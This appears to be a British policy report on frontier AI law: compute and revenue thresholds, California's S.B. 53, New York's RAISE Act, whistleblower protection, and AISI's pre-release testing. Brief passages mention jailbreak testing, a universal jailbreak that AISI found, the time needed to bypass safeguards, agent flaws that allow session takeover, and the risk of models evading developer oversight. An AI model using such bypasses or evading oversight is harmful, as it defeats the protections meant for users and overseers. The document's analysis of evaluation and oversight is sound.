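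### The size of the company

A revenue test is easy to apply because accountants already measure revenue and auditors check it. A company knows in January whether it passed $500 million the year before. California and New York count a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, the companies that control it or share an owner with it, so a large group cannot avoid the law by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

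Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A laboratory with no revenue but several billion dollars from investors could train a model as capable as anyone's. In California and New York, it would still count as a frontier developer if it crossed the compute threshold, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. California's revenue threshold was also the result of bargaining. A state Assembly committee analysis lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

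A test based only on revenue would miss a laboratory that has no product to sell. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory with no product would therefore be covered if its training and research spending exceeded those thresholds. A developer might label some of its research as something else, but it would struggle to hide $1 billion of spending that way.

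Michigan's H.B. 4668, which has not passed, would set thresholds based only on compute spending. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on compute to develop a model and more than $100 million on compute for models over the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure was meant for models like R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million, although the total cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. A dollar threshold goes out of date because the same money buys more operations each year.

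### Capability, users and designation

Measured capability is the test most closely tied to the concerns behind a frontier law. If legislators worry that a model could break into computer systems unaided, they could cover models that can do so. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. A developer would learn only after training that it had duties during training, and it would have to test the model before knowing whether the law required testing.

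The tester also affects the result. A model usually scores higher with better tools, more attempts and more time, so a developer could try to stay outside the law by limiting these in its tests. A benchmark score written into an Act would also probably be useless within a year or two. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

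Counting users is a poor way to identify frontier models, because the count starts after release. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model was dangerous, so a test based on users would have made it less likely to be covered. Such a test would also miss models in internal use, and nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model once people have copied it. User numbers are more useful as supporting evidence of how far harm could spread. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act uses them this way. It presumes that a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market, and the Commission takes that impact into account when deciding whether to designate the model. South Korea uses a million daily users as one of the tests for whether a foreign AI company must appoint a local representative.

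A designation power lets a regulator apply the law's duties to a particular model or company that falls below the numerical threshold. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. This is the best way to cover a small model with surprising abilities, but the regulator has to notice the model first, and the developer may not learn that it has duties until after release. A company can also challenge the decision, which takes time.

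A draft of California's S.B. 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk. Extending the bill's duties to them would still have required a new law. The enacted text dropped this reporting requirement and says only that such developers may pose significant risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

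### Does compute still track capability?

Compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. Frontier models still use many orders of magnitude more compute than a hospital's scheduling software, but it is much more doubtful that compute can distinguish one leading model from another.

The strongest evidence against a threshold of 10^26 operations came from a developer. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, so those models would fall below the threshold even under California's broad definition. Kaplan also thinks a developer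 could stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10^26, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may have used more. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's statute. But the duties to publish a safety framework and transparency reports cover only a company's frontier models, as the statute defines them. Anthropic could therefore release a highly capable model trained below the threshold with no legal duty to publish a transparency report on it. Under the statute, reporting incidents that involve such a model is "encouraged, but not required".

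OpenAI's older models show the same problem. A 10^26 line would have covered GPT-4.5, which is on Epoch's list of models above that level, but not o3, which isn't on the list. Yet o3, which OpenAI trained heavily with reinforcement learning to reason through problems, is the stronger model. It scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while GPT-4.5 scores 137.

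Replacing compute with another technical measurement may not help much. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. But GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3, so this measure would rank them wrongly too. Kaplan adds that a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. A company could look weak on a broad capability index only by making its product worse or by lying.

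Compute is becoming less useful mainly because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Suppose, as Nesov guesses, that an early version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. A company could then build an equally capable model with 10^26, and one more small improvement would bring the training run below California's line. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A university group therefore gains less from them than Anthropic does. This supports using compute to tell small developers from large ones, but it doesn't support a line at 10^26, since runs just below that are already enormous.

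Developers and users can also make a model more capable by using more computation when they run it. They might let it reason for an hour instead of a minute, or have it try a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. None of this changes its training compute. A model could be harmless with the amount of computation its developer used in testing but dangerous with more, which a customer might supply.

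Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the computation, so a law that counts only the computation used to train the smaller model will classify it as a minor system. New York's original Act had a rule for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed it. CSIS thinks they probably realised that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the rule would not cover.

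Fine-tuning by another company also raises the question of who counts as the developer. Firms that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A firm that retrains an open-weight model is harder to classify. The definition refers to the computing power that a person "has used", so the firm is probably not covered unless its own computation is very large. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. That would be 4 × 10^24 operations for the model in the worked example, and removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that.

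### Updating the number, or regulating the company

One reply is that regulators can change the threshold. In the EU the Commission can amend it, and in South Korea the government can do so by decree. The process is slower in California, where legislators removed a power for the attorney general to adjust the definitions by regulation. The enacted law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's regulator will publish recommendations from 2028. In both states the legislature would then have to pass an amendment.

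Lowering the compute threshold helps for a while. Anthropic's preferred 10^25 would probably cover many of the models that California's threshold leaves out, but the same gains in efficiency will make it less effective over time. A lower threshold also covers more old models that are no longer near the frontier, and models above it may prove harmless as the leading developers move on to 10^27. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, he objected that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. The Claude disclosure makes that objection look stronger than it did then.

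The alternative is to attach duties to the company. A law could identify developers by their total annual spending on AI research and apply its duties to each one's most capable models, however much computation a particular model took. This fits how developers now work. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Annual spending includes all of that work, most of which a threshold for one model leaves out. A company-based law can also cover internal models without argument over whether the latest version is a new model.

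A law that covers only large companies would place no duties on a start-up that distils a dangerous model for $20 million, or on volunteers who modify an open-weight one. It would also need to limit which of a large company's models it covers, so that Google, for example, would not have to write catastrophic-risk assessments for its spam filter.

### A definition that could last in Britain

A British Act could state that it applies to companies developing general-purpose models at or near the most capable level in the world. Regulations could then presume that a company is covered if it trains models using more than 10^25 operations, or if it trains general-purpose models and spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. It matters that meeting either test is enough. Anthropic's proposal covers only companies that meet both the compute test and a financial one, so a developer that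 became efficient enough to train below 10^25 operations would no longer be covered, however much it spent.

The duties should cover the company's most capable models, including internal ones and any below the compute threshold. For small developers, the regulator would need the power to designate a company based on evidence of what its model can do. AISI could supply that evidence, and the regulator should publish its reasons and give the company a quick appeal. Designation will sometimes come too late, but a compute threshold low enough to cover every developer that might need designating would also cover many harmless ones.

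Ministers should be able to change the figures by regulations that both Houses approve, after a review at least once a year. S.B. 53 has a sensible checklist for such a review, covering whether a company can tell early that the law applies, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Britain would have to work hardest on verification, because the developers with the most to disclose keep nearly all their records of computation and spending outside the country. The regulator would need a right to see these records, including those of affiliates abroad.

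## Duties to publish safety information and protect whistleblowers

The lightest binding duty a law can place on the developers it covers is disclosure. They must publish which dangers they test for, what they found and what they do about them, and the state punishes false statements. Developers still make every decision about their models, and the state does not judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

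Legislators like this option. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine of the rules and proposals it compared: write a safety framework, assess the model's risks, reduce those risks, and publish the framework, at least in redacted form. Companies had promised to do most of this before any legislature required it, so there is some evidence of how well voluntary promises work.

### The promises made at Seoul

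Britain was early to ask AI developers to publish their safety policies. The government encouraged the leading developers to release theirs before the Bletchley summit, according to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a paper it published five days before the summit opened.

Companies made more specific promises in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul. The number of signatories later reached 20. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below it. Companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that point. The signatories chose their own thresholds, and nobody could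 penalise a company that missed the deadline or published a framework with little substance.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by late 2025. Its 65 criteria came from risk management in older safety-critical industries and covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most of the companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or a level of capability at which they would pause development.

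The scores are low partly because the frameworks were judged by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of failure data that AI developers lack. The grades are also weak evidence of what a company does, since they assess only a document. But the companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, so a framework that doesn't specify when to stop falls short of that promise as well as the graders' ideal.

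*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public behaviour matched eight promises made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what companies disclosed, so a zero may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than poor security. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this is a fair argument for making disclosure compulsory.

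Voluntary commitments also have no independent body to judge whether companies keep them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company maintained that it was keeping them, and no court or regulator was responsible for settling the dispute.

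### California's S.B. 53

California's legislature found that many developers already published frameworks, but that their reporting was not always "consistent and sufficient". S.B. 53 therefore makes the industry's existing practice a legal requirement, with penalties for non-compliance.

A large frontier developer, meaning one above the revenue threshold, must write, publish and comply with a framework. The statute, in AGORA's text, lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures unreleased weights. The company must also describe how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the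 new version with a justification within 30 days.

Before or when releasing a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with seven basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluator complies by saying so. Developers can include all of this in the system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

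Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for models that stay inside the company. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so only officials see them.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years.

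The statute forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

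A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost a company more than the fine. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause. British drafters could easily avoid this gap.

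### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the one that will take effect. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that this earlier version barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

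This went well beyond disclosure, because the attorney general could have argued in court that a model was too dangerous to release even if its paperwork was complete. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the ban applied only if the harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities were a "substantial factor" in causing it. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no such qualifiers.

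Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced the original article with one modelled closely on S.B. 53. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky models and reduced the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers do not have to comply until 1 January 2027, so the Act has no compliance record yet.

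The amended law is still somewhat stricter than California's. Under the New York State Senate text, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A company needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Companies must also report serious incidents sooner than they would in California.

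New York is also creating a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay for it. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, they must file a statement of their ownership and contacts. This is closer to registration than licensing, since the statement describes the company, not the model's safety. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

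The New York office's power to write rules may matter more than any of these differences. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency has no broad rule-making power, and points to the New York department's long record in cybersecurity regulation. New York could therefore use regulations to specify what an adequate framework contains, while California would probably have to amend its statute.

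### Compliance in 2026

There is little official evidence on S.B. 53 because the first public summaries are not due until January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will then publish anonymised information about incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for reports from staff. The statute does not require either office to evaluate developers' frameworks.

In the best-known dispute so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken S.B. 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level, in case the model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long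 periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

The Midas Project could compare the release with OpenAI's framework only because OpenAI had published it. But the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by a sentence it wrote itself, and ambiguous wording favours the company that wrote it. The Midas Project could not take the question to court under S.B. 53, because only the attorney general can.

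### The incentive to promise little

Disclosure depends on readers who can act on what they learn. A bank choosing between two models can check whether each developer tests for sabotage by its own systems. Researchers can rank frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did, and a low-ranked company may want to improve. Neither state lets members of the public sue for a breach of its disclosure law, but both leave other legal rights intact, so an investor or an injured person might use a developer's broken promise as evidence in another claim.

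Neither statute sets a minimum standard for a framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that helps novices complete more than a stated share of the steps in making a pathogen, until independent experts have spent 200 hours trying and failing to break its safeguards. Another promises to "consider appropriate measures" when it judges a risk to be significant. Both have addressed thresholds and safeguards, but the first would break the law if it released such a model after only 150 hours of testing, while the second would find it hard to break the law at all.

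Companies can also separate what they promise from what the law enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for S.B. 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped the voluntary policy's pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. There may be good reasons to revise such a pledge, but a legal duty to follow a compliance framework does little to hold a company to stronger commitments in a voluntary policy.

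A developer could also run poor tests, reasonably believe the reassuring results and publish an accurate summary of them without breaking the ban on misleading statements.

A British disclosure law could deal with part of this without giving anyone the power to reject a model. It could require developers to define each threshold clearly enough for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed it, and to state which test they use and what action follows. AISI could publish its opinion of each framework, which would embarrass developers whose frameworks are vague and give ministers evidence on whether they need stronger powers. The EU's Code of Practice already sets much more demanding standards than the American statutes do.

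### What protection staff have

A developer's staff are the people most likely to know when one of its published statements is false. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

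That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

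S.B. 53 addresses part of that complaint. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against one who does. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to show that the developer broke any law. Reports of violations of S.B. 53 have the same protection. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

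Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who makes a report and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

The rules on proof may be the most useful part for an employee in court. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. That is a higher standard than civil courts normally use. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

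Motive is hard to establish without such a rule. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. S.B. 53's new protections might not have applied, because they concern catastrophic risks and violations of the Act.

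S.B. 53's new whistleblower protections cover few people. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a falsified test result has to rely on California's older whistleblower statute. S.B. 53 helps that engineer indirectly by making some false safety statements illegal, which gives the engineer a violation to report. But the new protections do not extend to anyone who goes to the press or the public, as the signatories of the 2024 letter did.

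The whistleblower chapter covers more models than the rest of the Act. It refers to foundation models in general, with no compute threshold for the model itself. Risk staff at a frontier developer can therefore report dangers from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

New York's law has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS. In Congress, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who disclose a company's failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers, even if the company has broken no law. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers this the bill's most important feature. The bill would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign state steal model weights. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the pending proposals.

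### What British employment law covers

British whistleblowing law is already broader than California's in some ways. Parliament created the modern protection for whistleblowers in the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which amended the Employment Rights Act 1996, according to the government-commissioned study *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, says this protection applies from a worker's first day and covers agency workers, trainees and freelancers as well as employees.

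To qualify for protection, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows past, present or likely wrongdoing of a listed type. The listed types include danger to health and safety. The government guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* adds that the worker must use a proper channel, such as the employer or a "prescribed person" (a regulator or other body that the law designates to receive such reports).

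A worker in Britain who thinks a lawful model could help someone make a pathogen has a reasonable route to whistleblower protection. The law does not require the worker to be a risk specialist, or the danger to threaten 50 people. But without a frontier AI regulator, the worker may struggle to find someone outside the company who can act on the report. MPs are also prescribed persons, but they cannot inspect a model. Parliament could name AISI or a new regulator to receive these reports, which would be one of the easiest parts of a frontier law to write.

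The protection helps Google DeepMind's staff in London much more than a researcher in San Francisco. The four experts who opened the Commons business committee's hearing on 13 October were Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving, co-founder of the organisation Resolution (witness list, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026).

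*AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that one former OpenAI researcher told the committee about an Anthropic employee who had considered a five per cent chance that AI was plotting against humanity. This second-hand estimate is very weak evidence of the true probability, but MPs can learn something from it about opinion inside a company that they would be unlikely to find in a published framework. Current employees know more about the newest models than former employees do, but they also have more to lose by speaking. In its November report, the committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps and called on the government to close it.

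### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single light-touch national standard in place of state AI laws, and it has tried several ways to get one. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation as part of a large budget bill, then dropped it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI funding.

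On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's reference to "50 discordant" state standards. The order created a litigation task force and raised the possibility of restricting federal funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal statute that would override existing and future state rules.

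An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court that the Constitution or existing federal law overrides the statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a challenge. Even so, S.B. 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act in March. S.B. 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also bars California's cities and counties from adding their own frontier rules, so the state accepts the argument against a patchwork of rules within its borders.

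The midterm elections of November 2026 made simple pre-emption of state laws harder. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The more likely route is a bargain that replaces the state laws with a national disclosure duty. CSIS thinks the state laws could be a blueprint for it. How much such a law protected the public would depend on whether it kept the states' duties or weakened them.

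British officials and businesses can read the documents that California requires companies to publish for free. If Congress overrode S.B. 53 with a weaker law, Britain would have to rely on the companies' goodwill for that information too. A British disclosure duty would guard against this, and developers could meet it with the documents they had already written for California. Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it legislates is hard to apply to a duty to provide something already on the company's website.

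## Testing models before release

Under a disclosure law, a developer tests its own model and reports the results. If an outside body also tests the model before release, officials can compare its results with the developer's while there is still time to make changes. In Britain, AISI does this testing by agreement with the companies.

### How a government test works

AISI and the developer first agree which model AISI will examine, for how long, and how it will protect commercial secrets. The developer normally keeps the weights on its own servers and lets AISI's staff connect to the model remotely.

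How much testers can learn depends on the access a developer gives them. With ordinary access, they see what a customer would see. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, they learn that its safeguards blocked that request, but not whether the model could answer it without them. To find out, they need a version without safeguards, which attempts whatever they ask. Internal documents also save time, since testers who know how a filter works can go straight to its weak points. No British law requires developers to provide this access, but OpenAI said that when AISI tested the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, the company supplied versions with the safeguards removed, prototypes of the safeguards and some internal policy guidance.

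Versions of the same model can differ greatly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. A tester with access only to Fable would mostly be measuring Anthropic's filters.

AISI concentrates on cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and the strength of safeguards. In a typical cyber test, the model works as an agent on an isolated network and has to prove that it broke in by finding a hidden piece of text. For biology, testers ask the model to plan experiments and diagnose failed ones, and sometimes compare novices with and without its help. To test safeguards, specialists look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained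 it to refuse.

AISI runs many of these tests on Inspect, software it wrote and published. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, a procedure that gives the model its instructions and tools, and a scorer that marks the answers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including in the United States. A second body can therefore rerun a test and check the result.

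The developer controls the testing timetable, which is why AISI had only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5. Agent tasks can run for hours, and testers have to repeat them. The developer may still be adjusting the model during testing, so even a careful report can describe a version that customers never use.

AISI then gives its findings to the developer, which can fix the problem, ask for another test or release the model anyway. In 2025, for example, CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release.

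A model's dangerous ability is much harder to respond to than a hole in its defences, because a developer cannot patch a model overnight to remove its knowledge of how to attack a power station. AISI can warn the company and ministers, but no British authority can block the release. In October Narayan could only advise developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

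### What AISI has to work with

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, by Narayan's count, and £80 million a year in funding. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI pays less than the private sector but has recruited very good people.

The number of new models is a more practical constraint on AISI than the gap between its budget and worldwide spending on AI. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least four: the one behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A hundred specialists cannot study each of them for months, and they also have to write new tests once models can pass the old ones. Business Quarter reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, compared AISI's budget with worldwide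 AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year. That is £25,000 for every £1 that AISI receives. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a testing body does not have to match what companies spend on data centres.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes test results that are useful to legislators as well as developers. In one comparison, it found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Restricting a closed model therefore delays access to similar capabilities for less time than it used to.

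AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around safeguards that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the expert time needed to get around the biological safeguards rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours of work would deter a casual troublemaker, but probably not a determined group.

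### The record of voluntary access

Six months after the leading companies made their promise at Bletchley, the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to access some of their models. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the MPs called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports the MPs' concern that AISI might have trouble getting access in future because it had no power to compel developers.

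The new Labour government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By July 2025 ministers were less definite. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when the minister, Feryal Clark, was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, she began by repeating that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use.

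The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro that year exposed a related weakness. When the model launched, the public had no document showing who had tested it or when. AISI does not routinely publish a list of which models it tested before release, which it received late and which it never received. Publishing one would not require legislation and would answer most of the questions the committee asked in 2024.

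AISI seems to have had good access to models by the spring of 2026. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons on 20 May that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, including on Anthropic's Mythos. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a full evaluation to a few days of hurried testing.

AISI's access to models before release then broke down. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan quotes a US official's explanation: "Because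 they're American companies". By then the two companies had launched Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described this as the second blow to AISI in a month.

The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, so AISI's access to the company's newest models was in doubt for nearly six weeks.

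This failure was different from the one in 2024. The committee had worried about companies that didn't want to cooperate, whereas in September a foreign government asked companies that had cooperated in the past to stop doing so. AISI's skills had not changed, so Narayan's explanation for Britain's access, "state capacity", can only be partial.

### The American plan for voluntary review

CAISI also tests models by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed them too. The agreements let CAISI examine models before release, but no statute requires a developer to sign one.

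The White House planned a broader system of voluntary review, postponed it in May 2026, and issued it as an executive order on 2 June. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the White House is asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

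Officials completed the detailed framework at the start of August. The White House confirmed this but would not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, what the government tested for, or what would count as a bad result.

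In practice the administration went further than the order. In July CNBC reported that officials were dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that story, includes a White House official's reply that the government does not approve releases. In September the White House again made only a request about AISI, which Anthropic appears to have followed.

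A government with this much influence over a company can get much of what a statute would give it. It can do so without published rules, a right of appeal or a vote in Congress, which is a poor way to run a safety regime. Britain has much less influence over these developers, so it is less able to get the same result by asking.

### What a testing duty could contain

A British duty would begin with a right of access. If the Act said only that a developer must "provide access", the developer could comply by handing over a customer login. The Act should therefore list what AISI can ask for: the version the developer intends to release, a version without safeguards, the model's recorded reasoning and the developer's own test results.

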